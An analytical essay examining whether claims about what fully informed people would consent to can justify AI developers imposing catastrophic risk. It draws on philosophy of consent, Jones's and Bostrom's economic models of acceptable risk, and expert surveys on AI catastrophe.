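# Who decides what fully informed people would consent to regarding AI risk

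## The claim that informed people would accept the risk

Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions, such as being awake or fully informed. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient, and some political philosophers have used it to explain how a state can have authority over people who never agreed to its rule. It can also be used to defend building advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who build the most capable AI systems expect the technology to cure most major diseases, but also take seriously the possibility that it will kill all or most people. They have not asked the rest of the world whether it accepts that risk. A defender could reply that people would accept it if they had all the facts.

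In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the risk from advanced AI to a taxi ride in which the driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse, but he also notes that this driver at least asks. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at stake. A defender of Altman would start by pointing out that a useful AI model is worth more than five minutes.

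Written out in steps, the defence runs as follows:

1. A fully informed person would accept this probability of catastrophe in return for these benefits.
2. AI developers may impose on everyone any risk that a fully informed person would accept.
3. Therefore AI developers may impose this risk on everyone.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is a prediction about what a hypothetical person would choose, and premise 2 is a moral principle about what that prediction permits. Philosophers use the term "idealization" for the step from actual people to improved versions of them, such as better informed or more consistent ones. The idealized agent is the imagined person whose agreement the argument relies on, and the claimant is whoever asserts what others would consent to.

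### What AI company leaders have said about permission

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on CBS's *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and he described AI as an experiment on which Anthropic was trying to put guardrails, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. A few months later, he told an Indian podcast that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

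Amodei's 2026 essays give reasons for building AI despite the risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he called for slower progress but argued that a decision not to build would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, answered "Dario is right". Neither reply, as quoted in Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, addresses what the public would accept.

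None of these statements includes the claim that informed people would agree to the risk. The numbered argument above is therefore a reconstruction, and this evidence does not support attributing it to Amodei or Altman. If anything, Amodei's remarks about elections and about society having a say are in tension with it. But a person who thinks the benefits justify going ahead, and who admits that nobody gave permission, still has to justify acting without it. One possible justification is that people would consent if they were informed. Another is that somebody else will build the technology anyway, which does not depend on permission. Häggström lists this second claim among the motives he sees in the industry, but warns that explaining a behaviour does not excuse it.

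In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) objects to describing AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' and governments' choices change the risk. If he is right, "this probability of catastrophe" in premise 1 has no definite value until someone specifies how the developers will behave. A person might accept the gamble from a company that tests its systems for two years but refuse it from one that tests for two weeks.

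### Why anyone appeals to imagined agreement

Consent is actual when a person gives it in words or by signing. It is tacit when a person gives it through conduct, as a boxer permits his opponent to hit him by climbing into the ring. Hypothetical consent is only a claim about what a person would have said, made without any word or act from that person.

Actual consent seems better than a guess about what people would consent to, but requiring it from everyone would lead to deadlock, as the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) shows in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. If nobody may expose me to a risk without my agreement, I can stop everyone in my town from driving, and my neighbour can stop me from burning coal for heat. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". In later work, which Häggström quotes, Hansson adds that a procedure without the individual's right to opt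 out does not deserve the name of informed consent. Billions of people cannot each have a veto over AI, and any weaker arrangement exposes some of them to a risk they refused.

Lotte Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, reaches a compatible conclusion by comparing medicine with technology. Informed consent gives a patient the final decision about her own body. A new technology usually affects many people, and they disagree about whether it is needed, so Asveld recommends a more extensive procedure for technology but less decisive authority for each individual.

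Hypothetical consent seems to avoid the stalemate, since nobody has to collect eight billion answers and nobody can block the project. It also has a respectable everyday use. An unconscious patient arrives in an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for a transfusion and she cannot give it, yet almost everyone thinks they may go ahead, because she would have agreed had she been awake. (Medicine has a formal rule of this kind, substituted judgment, under which someone else chooses what the patient would have chosen.)

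But the patient cannot answer, and she will die if the doctors wait. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill can answer, and they are in no such emergency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes that there is no emergency, comparing advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

### Dworkin's objection and Enoch's reply

The best-known objection to premise 2 comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In 1975 he criticized John Rawls, who had derived principles of justice from what people would agree to in an imagined starting position. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, applies the point to consent. Consenting is using a power, and a power has its effect only when its owner uses it, just as a runner gets the medal only if she wins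 the race, not if she would have won under other conditions.

Enoch adds a further difficulty, which he calls the Transitivity Argument. Suppose that the transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented, and that she would have consented because she wants to live. Then the transfusion is permissible because she wants to live, and her imagined consent seems unnecessary to the justification. The same reasoning applies to AI. If informed people would accept the risk for the sake of cures, then the cures either justify the risk or don't, and appealing to consent adds nothing.

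Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters, and his main evidence is the case of a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids the transfusion. Survival would be just as good for her as for the first patient, and neither has said anything. Yet there is some moral difference between treating the two, and the obvious way to describe it is that the first would have agreed and the second would have refused.

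This also suggests an answer to the Transitivity Argument. The first patient might have agreed out of fear of death, duty to her family, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor need not know which. The transfusion is permissible because she would have agreed for whatever reason, just as actual consent counts whatever the motive behind it. Enoch thinks this answer suits conditions such as "had she been conscious" or "had he been well informed". It suits "had he been rational" less well, at least where being rational means responding to good reasons, because applying the test then requires judging the person's reasons. So a claimant who shifts from what *informed* people would accept to what *reasonable* people would accept gives up much of this defence.

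Dworkin's objection needs a different reply. Enoch argues that idealization is legitimate when the imagined response serves the purpose for which we wanted the actual one. Imagined water doesn't, because we wanted water to drink. Whether imagined consent serves its purpose depends on why we wanted consent, and Enoch finds two reasons, both of which people call autonomy.

One is non-alienation, which means not being treated against one's own deep commitments. The Christian Scientist's faith is part of who she is, so overriding her refusal of a transfusion is an assault on her self. It would not be the same kind of assault to override a patient who refused only because of a terror of needles that he would gladly be rid of. The other is sovereignty, or having the say. Enoch's example is his daughter, who sometimes keeps the salt from him at dinner for the sake of his health. No deep commitment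 of his depends on salt, but it is his food and his body, so the decision belongs to him once he insists.

Hypothetical agreement can serve non-alienation, because one can treat a silent person in line with what she cares about most, but it cannot serve sovereignty. If the decision is mine, what I would have decided under other conditions does not replace what I actually decide, so Enoch fully concedes Dworkin's point here. He also thinks that sovereignty is central in politics, since a dictatorship whose policies happened to match all its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. He calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent hopeless.

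Exposing the whole population to AI risk seems much more like politics than like the emergency room, because the people affected are conscious, they disagree, and one decision will bind all of them. If so, even a perfectly accurate prediction of what everyone would accept leaves out something they are owed. When Amodei says "society must have a say", he is demanding sovereignty in exactly Enoch's sense, which no prediction can provide.

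A vote would give the subjects of Enoch's dictatorship the say they lack without bringing back the universal veto, since no single voter could block the result. Häggström proposes something similar for AI, with collective consent given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He adds that we have none of this at present.

Hansson's approach does not depend on consent, actual or hypothetical. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when something overrides it. A greater total benefit is not enough, because one person's gain could then justify endangering another. Requiring every risk to benefit each person exposed to it is too strict, since that would rule out driving. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks within a larger system, but he also requires the system to be fair, because a society could otherwise assign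 all the dangerous work to one class that was barely better off for it. His final criterion permits exposing a person to risk only as "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". A developer who accepted this criterion would have to show that each exposed person receives a fair share of the gains, and it would not be enough to claim that she would have consented.

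### What every version of the argument must specify

Someone who accepts premise 2 must still establish premise 1. Asveld distinguishes estimating a risk from judging whether it is worth taking. Experts have real authority over the estimate, although their assumptions also influence it. Whether the risk is worth taking is a moral judgment, and expertise gives no special standing there. Information alone can't determine whether fully informed people would accept the risk, so anyone who claims they would must also specify those people's other traits, such as their values.

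The people whose agreement counts could be each actual person, an average person or a reasonable person, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical plant. The plant can send a repairman to stop it, with a 90% chance that he dies, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death each. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 10 from releasing the gas. An average person, equally likely to be any of the 10,001 people involved, would agree to send him, because her chance of death is about 1 in 11,000 if he goes and about 1 in 1,000 if the plant releases the gas. The actual repairman would be unlikely to agree, and the actual neighbours have no reason to agree to the gas. Non-alienation concerns a particular person's commitments, so the agreement of an average person, who has none, cannot secure it.

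Whether an agent accepts the gamble also depends on the agent's beliefs, above all the probability of catastrophe. Häggström reports that Amodei put this probability at 10 to 25% in 2023, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development for a risk of extinction below 2%. Aaronson calls this figure his Faust parameter. It is a risk cut-off, the highest probability of catastrophe at which an agent still accepts the gamble. An agent with Aaronson's cut-off would refuse at Amodei's estimate but accept at an estimate of 1%. The decision also depends on whether the estimate covers one model or AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying the 2% cut-off to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the total would pass 50% at the thirty-fifth.

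The cut-off depends on the agent's risk attitude, meaning how much weight a person gives to bad outcomes beyond their probability, or how fast extra gains lose value for that person. Hansson doubts hypothetical consent because these attitudes differ. If one informed person weighs every outcome by its probability and another looks only at the worst case, they can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the gamble. No single rule for decisions under risk is generally accepted. Hansson points out that if the claimant gives every imagined person the same rule, the rule settles the matter rather than their agreement.

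The agent also needs values, including a view of whose lives count. Häggström considers a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths if only the eight billion people now alive count, but 10 billion if we count the 10<sup>16</sup> people who Bostrom estimates might live on Earth in future. What counts as a benefit also depends on values. Asveld quotes opponents of new mobile-phone masts who saw no use for them except to supply games to "addicted consumers", and more information about the masts might not have changed their minds.

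Finally, in practice the claimant chooses the imagined person's beliefs, tolerance for risk and values. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and observes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The same worry applies if an AI company asserts premise 1, because the people making these choices would earn money when the imagined person says yes.

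## Two calculations of the risk people would accept

Once someone has filled in the imagined person's beliefs, tolerance for risk and values, they can calculate her risk cut-off. Two published models do this in full. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how long a society should use a technology that makes it rich but might kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom works out when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would lengthen the lives of people now alive.

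Neither author claims to have shown that anyone would consent. Jones looks for the choice with the highest expected welfare, and Bostrom starts by looking for the one with the highest life expectancy. To get premise 1 from either result, a claimant has to assume that a fully informed person would choose whatever scores highest on that measure. This assumption is easy to make without noticing. *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that Jones found that "people would accept a substantial chance that AI would end humanity". In the same article, Jones refers more carefully to "people with log preferences in the simple model" and warns that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive.

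### Jones's rule for when to stop

Jones imagines a society whose only decision is how many years, T, to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption is e<sup>gT</sup> times its starting level and the chance that humanity has survived is e<sup>−δT</sup>. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

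One more year of AI raises everyone's consumption by g, but it also puts everyone's life at risk with probability δ. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the utility (roughly, the wellbeing) of living for a year at that level, and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts the value of the year into consumption, and dividing by c expresses it as a multiple of what the person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ × v(c) is smaller than g, so the society should stop when

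v(c) = g/δ

A typical US estimate values the life of a 40-year-old at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, and v(c) starts at about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, so the society switches on the AI and keeps using it until growing wealth raises v(c) to 10. With a 2% annual risk, g/δ is only 5, which is already below v(c), so the society never switches the AI on. The decision changes at an annual risk of about 1.7%. Jones says that his values of 1% and 2% are "completely made up".

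How much risk builds up before v(c) reaches 10 depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Jones uses the function u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1−γ), which becomes ū + log c when γ is 1. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to her if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Jones sets average US consumption today to 1 and picks ū so that v(c) starts at 6 in every case. The results below assume a 1% annual risk.

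| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption when v(c) reaches 10 | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

All three imagined people believe the same facts and put the same value on a year of life today, but they differ in how much good they think wealth can do. If γ is 2, an average American life today has a utility of 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. If γ is 1, utility has no upper limit, and the 55-fold increase raises it from 6 to 10.

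These percentages are the total risk at the best stopping point, which can differ from the highest risk a person would accept. If the 55-fold increase were offered as a single gamble, the person with a γ of 1 would accept up to a 40% risk of extinction, because a 60% chance of a utility of 10 is as good as a certain utility of 6. The person with a γ of 2 would accept up to 14%. The total risk can also rise when the technology gets safer. If the annual risk fell to 0.5%, the person with a γ of 1 would run the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%.

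### When AI also lengthens lives

In his second model, Jones calculates cut-offs directly. Society chooses once between adopting AI and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time probability δ that everyone dies immediately. Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, giving less weight to later years, and calls the total U. Adopting AI is worthwhile as long as δ is below

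δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

This gives a cut-off of 4.9% if γ is 2 and 1.9% if γ is 3. If AI also halves the annual death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cut-offs rise to 29.0% and 26.5%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A person who cares about her total chance of dying can weigh a lower chance of dying from cancer directly against a higher chance of dying from AI, whereas extra consumption loses value as she gets richer.

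Nearly all of this increase comes from longer lives. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, Jones's formula would still give a cut-off of about 26% for a γ of 2. If AI made everyone infinitely rich but did not change mortality, the cut-off would be only 7.1%. Anyone who claims that cautious people would accept a one-in-four risk of extinction is therefore assuming something like a doubling of life expectancy, and has to defend that medical forecast.

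Giving later years more weight can also lower or raise the cut-off, depending on the medical forecast. Jones gives them much more weight by lowering his discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. For a γ of 2 and infinite wealth, the cut-off drops from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cut-off rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. At a constant birth rate, fewer deaths mean more people alive in every future year, and Jones's planner counts all of them. Much of the 91% may therefore come from people who don't exist yet, so a claimant can't present it as the answer of anyone now alive.

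These figures come from the working paper. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) is a later version, published in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Jones summarized its findings in the slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). The slides again give 33% for a γ of 1. They give "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, and 25% for a γ of 3 when AI halves mortality. The main pattern is the same as in the working paper, but the slides no longer give 4% and 4.9% for a γ of 2.

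A change in the model probably explains the lower figure. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary and extension on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden (2024) writes that the revised model lets the planner discount future generations at a different rate from the one people apply to their own later years. Ordinary growth of 2% would make those generations fairly rich anyway, so a planner who gives them more weight has less to gain from faster growth and more to lose from extinction.

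### Giving the imagined person more options

The simple version of Jones's model has no growth once the AI is off, so the imagined person chooses between AI and stagnation. Houlden keeps the person and the AI the same but adds ordinary growth of 2% a year outside the period of AI use. For a person with a γ just above 1, this shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

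Houlden also lets her postpone the decision. In his examples, a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk by a tenth or less improves welfare only when γ is fairly low. Otherwise, delaying growth reduces welfare more than the added safety increases it. In August 2025 he reported a coding error in his table of the best pause lengths. With the corrected code, the best pause is longer than zero in some settings.

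People can also pay to reduce a risk instead of simply accepting or refusing it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the same $10 million value of life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In his slides, Jones spreads this over two decades and gets about 5% of GDP a year, even if future generations count for nothing. He notes that this figure doesn't account for how well the spending would work. If it worked at all well, the person who accepts a 2% risk in the first model would want developers to spend heavily on reducing that risk before she agreed to it.

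### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares developing AI to surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, and objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because forgoing AI would not make anyone safe. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months. Bypass surgery could kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. Whether she should have it, and when, depends on her tolerance for risk, how much she cares about distant years, and whether a more skillful surgeon may become available. In a hospital, she would also make this decision herself, but Bostrom's model has no equivalent of her consent.

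Bostrom's first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year, so that life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy whenever

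(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

The cut-off is 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%. At a risk of 97%, life expectancy after a launch would be 42 years, slightly better than 40. But that figure is an average of two very different outcomes. Each person has a 97% chance of dying at once and a 3% chance of living for many centuries.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. He also considers the case where aging remains unsolved and life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60. The cut-off is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. As in Jones's model, the result depends heavily on medical progress if all goes well. The cut-off also rises if life gets better, so if each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the 33% would become 67%.

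In later versions, Bostrom gives less weight to distant years. With a 3% annual discount rate, his formula gives a now-or-never cut-off of 44% instead of 97%, because most of the 1,400 years are far away.

Bostrom also allows extra years to lose value as a life gets longer, using a γ of 0.26 from research in health economics. This γ is not comparable with Jones's, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Without discounting, Bostrom's γ lowers the cut-off only from 97% to 93%. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. A person with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse, but she would accept the gamble if the chance of death were just under 40%, which many people would presumably still refuse.

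### What waiting does to the 97%

The surgery patient can wait for a better surgeon, and AI developers can wait for safety research. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the annual death rate now (1/40), m<sub>1</sub> the death rate after a successful launch (1/1400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

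(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19%. A person who would accept a 97% risk rather than never launch would refuse a 20% risk if she could wait eight months instead. If the risk starts at 50%, she should wait a little over nine years. Waiting would raise life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch.

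If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the threshold rises to 69%, because waiting achieves little. If it removes half, the threshold falls to about 3%, but the risk also drops to that level quickly. This is why Bostrom finds that both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, while intermediate rates favour the longest waits. Anyone who bases a claim on the 97% figure has to explain why waiting would be impossible or useless.

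Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study, and in many of his scenarios the best plan includes pausing at that point for a few months or years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is a policy that allows an early launch if the system keeps passing and requires more work if it keeps failing. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. An informed person might accept such a policy but refuse a fixed launch date, which fits Amodei's objection to treating the risk as a throw of the dice.

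Bostrom's models take a person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for other work. He also says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Nobody has full control over the timing, and a badly designed pause could have effects outside the model, such as moving development to less scrupulous actors or into secret military programs.

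### The average person in both models

Both models use an imagined average person. Jones's has average US consumption and places an average value on her life, and Bostrom's has the world's average number of years left to live. Economists call such a person a representative agent. Using one makes the calculation possible, but Hansson's repairman example shows that an average person may agree to something that the people actually involved would refuse. Jones and Bostrom both say that people in different circumstances should answer differently.

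In Jones's model, poor people should be more willing to gamble because extra consumption benefits them more. With a γ of 2 and a 1% annual risk, a person with half the average US consumption would accept a total risk of about 11%, compared with 4% for the average person, while someone with twice the average would refuse to switch the AI on. At a 2% annual risk, the average person would also refuse, but the poorer person would still accept a total risk of about 10%. These figures assume that AI raises the poor person's consumption as fast as everyone else's. If the gains went mainly to the owners of AI companies, the poor person would have much less reason to accept the risk.

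Age has a similar effect in Bostrom's model. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, a person with ten years left should want to launch once the risk falls below 48%, while a person with seventy years left should wait until it falls to 11%. The average person's threshold of 19% suits neither of them. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want to launch earlier than people who are comfortable and secure, and that giving priority to the worst off would also mean launching earlier. But he notes that self-interest may not predict what people would say, since a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake.

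An average also doesn't show who dies. Jones points out that his planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction, and that many people think these are different. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His first inequality would then favour a launch certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the other 4% lived another 1,400 years, because the average would be 56 years. It would be very strange to say that the 96% had consented.

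Jones also doubts that the people building AI resemble the average person. He told SIEPR that entrepreneurs may be more tolerant of risk. If they assume everyone shares their attitude, they will imagine a person with a γ near 1, who accepts a one-in-three overall chance of extinction when the annual risk is 1%.

The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The rows on half the average consumption, discounting, the value of extra years and waiting use the authors' formulas with new inputs. The two gradual-use results for a γ of 2 and the one-off results come from the model in Jones's working paper, so the published version may differ.

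| Calculation | Input changed | Accepted risk before | Accepted risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, gradual use, 1% annual risk | γ from 1 to 2 | 33% | 4% |
| Jones, gradual use, γ = 1 | Annual extinction risk from 1% to 2% | 33% | 0% |
| Jones, gradual use, γ = 2, 1% annual risk | Consumption from the US average to half of it | 4% | 11% |
| Jones, one-off risk, γ = 2 | AI halves mortality | 4.9% | 29.0% |
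| Jones, one-off risk, γ = 3 | AI halves mortality | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| Jones, one-off risk, γ = 2 | Growth from 10% a year to infinite wealth | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Bostrom, now or never | Life expectancy after success from 1,400 years to 60 | 97% | 33% |
| Bostrom, now or never | Discount rate from 0 to 3% a year | 97% | 44% |
| Bostrom, now or never | γ for extra years of life from 0 to 0.26 | 97% | 93% |
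| Bostrom, immediate launch | Waiting becomes possible and removes 10% of the risk each year | 97% | 19% |

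## Setting the beliefs

To apply a risk cut-off, someone must compare it with a probability of catastrophe. Calling the imagined person "fully informed" doesn't determine which probability she believes, because the phrase can mean at least three things.

"Fully informed" could mean that a person knows how everything will turn out. She would refuse if AI were going to kill her and agree if it were going to make her healthy and rich, so she would have no gamble to consent to. Anyone who claims that she would agree is only predicting that AI will go well.

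More plausibly, it means she has all the evidence now available. This seems fair, since developers also have to decide on present evidence, but some of that evidence is not public. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives phrase things to sound sensible in the press, while he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, a person who had read everything published would still lack some relevant evidence.

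Sharing all the evidence would not give two people the same beliefs either, because each combines it with what she believed before. Suppose one person starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and another with 25%, and both learn of a test result that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies her odds by three. The first person rises to 0.3% and the second to 50%. Neither has made a mistake, and they are further apart in percentage points than before. To push the first person above 4.9%, one of Jones's cut-offs, the test result would have to be about 50 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

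Finally, being fully informed could mean believing what experts believe. Most people form their beliefs about vaccines and bridges this way. This works when experts roughly agree, but they don't agree even roughly about AI catastrophe.

### How likely the benefits are and who gets them

Besides a belief about the probability of catastrophe, she needs beliefs about how large and how likely the benefits are, who will receive them, and what will happen if the developers hold back.

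In their simplest calculations, Jones and Bostrom assume that the benefits of AI are certain as long as humanity survives. AI researchers are less sure. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked them how good or bad it would be for humanity, in the long run, to have machines that outperform people at every task. On average, the 2,704 respondents gave a 23% chance to "extremely good" outcomes, 29% to "on balance good" ones and 21% to "more or less neutral" ones. They gave the remaining 27% to bad outcomes, including 9% to extremely bad ones such as extinction.

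If survivors got the benefits of AI only half the time, and otherwise lived as they would have without it, Jones's cut-offs would fall from 29% to 17% and from 4.9% to 2.5%. So someone who claims that informed people would consent, and is confident about the risk but vague about the benefits, has not yet shown that anyone would accept the risk.

A person cannot tell from a large total benefit what she herself will get. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. Even if governments and companies take practical precautions, these experts see a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from the centralization of power, and the same from inequality and unemployment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a standing panel of experts in May and June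 2026. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. A person who expects to live under an authoritarian government might refuse a risk that she would take for the same economic growth in a democracy.

### What happens if the developers hold back

A gamble has to be compared with an alternative. Bostrom's 97% cut-off, for example, fell to 19% once waiting became possible. But the alternative can carry risks too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert puts the probability of this happening by 2100 at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, and at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in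 2030. A person with a cut-off of 9% would refuse a 10% risk of death if the alternative were safe, but if the alternative carried a 2% risk, she would accept any risk up to 10.8%.

The answer changes most if somebody else will build the technology anyway. Let success be worth 1 to her and death 0. If her ordinary cut-off is c, then life without AI is worth 1 − c, since a gamble with exactly that risk is no better or worse for her. If the developer builds with risk p, she can expect 1 − p. If the developer holds back, a rival builds with probability r and risk q, and otherwise nobody builds. Assuming that the rival would bring her the same benefits, she accepts when

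1 − p > r(1 − q) + (1 − r)(1 − c)

which simplifies to

p < rq + (1 − r)c

Her new cut-off is an average of the rival's risk and her old cut-off, with the rival's risk weighted by the probability that the rival builds. If her old cut-off is 4.9% and the rival's project carries a 25% risk, her new cut-off is 15% when the rival has an even chance of building and 25% when the rival is certain to build. In the last case, she prefers the safer builder, however cautious she is and whatever she thinks of the benefits.

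The formula assumes that the developer's project replaces the rival's. If the rival builds anyway, the developer's project adds to the danger. Two independent projects with risks of 20% and 25% give a combined risk of 40%, compared with 25% from the rival alone. Two companies can also each use the other as the reason to build, each convinced that it is the safer one, with the result that both build and both risks are taken.

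A rival's behaviour can also change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. That would be very difficult, but if informed people refused and their refusal bound every developer, no rival would build. A claimant who takes it as certain that a rival will build assumes that the rival would ignore everyone's refusal. The imagined person has then agreed only that one builder is safer than another, which is much less than agreeing to the risk.

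AI researchers disagree about the best alternative too. When AI Impacts surveyed them in December 2024, 34% said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower progress and 29% said the current pace, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

### What experts believe about catastrophe

AI Impacts ran this survey among researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and released the results in September 2026. About 10% of those invited replied, which left 1,580 respondents after screening. According to Portfolio, employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Respondents' median probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10%, twice the median from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After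 a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the earlier figures and the full wording of the question.

The table sets these results beside the two newer expert studies, which used other definitions.

| Source of the figures | Who answered | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares, citing AI Impacts' 2023 survey | 1,321 AI researchers | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
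| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' December 2024 survey | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by late 2030 | Mean 21.5% without new precautions |

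These outcomes are very different. A large hurricane can cause a $100 billion loss, and people who have lost control of their future may still be alive. Jones's cut-offs are for the death of everyone, so a claimant or critic who compares any of these percentages with those cut-offs is treating a broader set of outcomes as if it were extinction.

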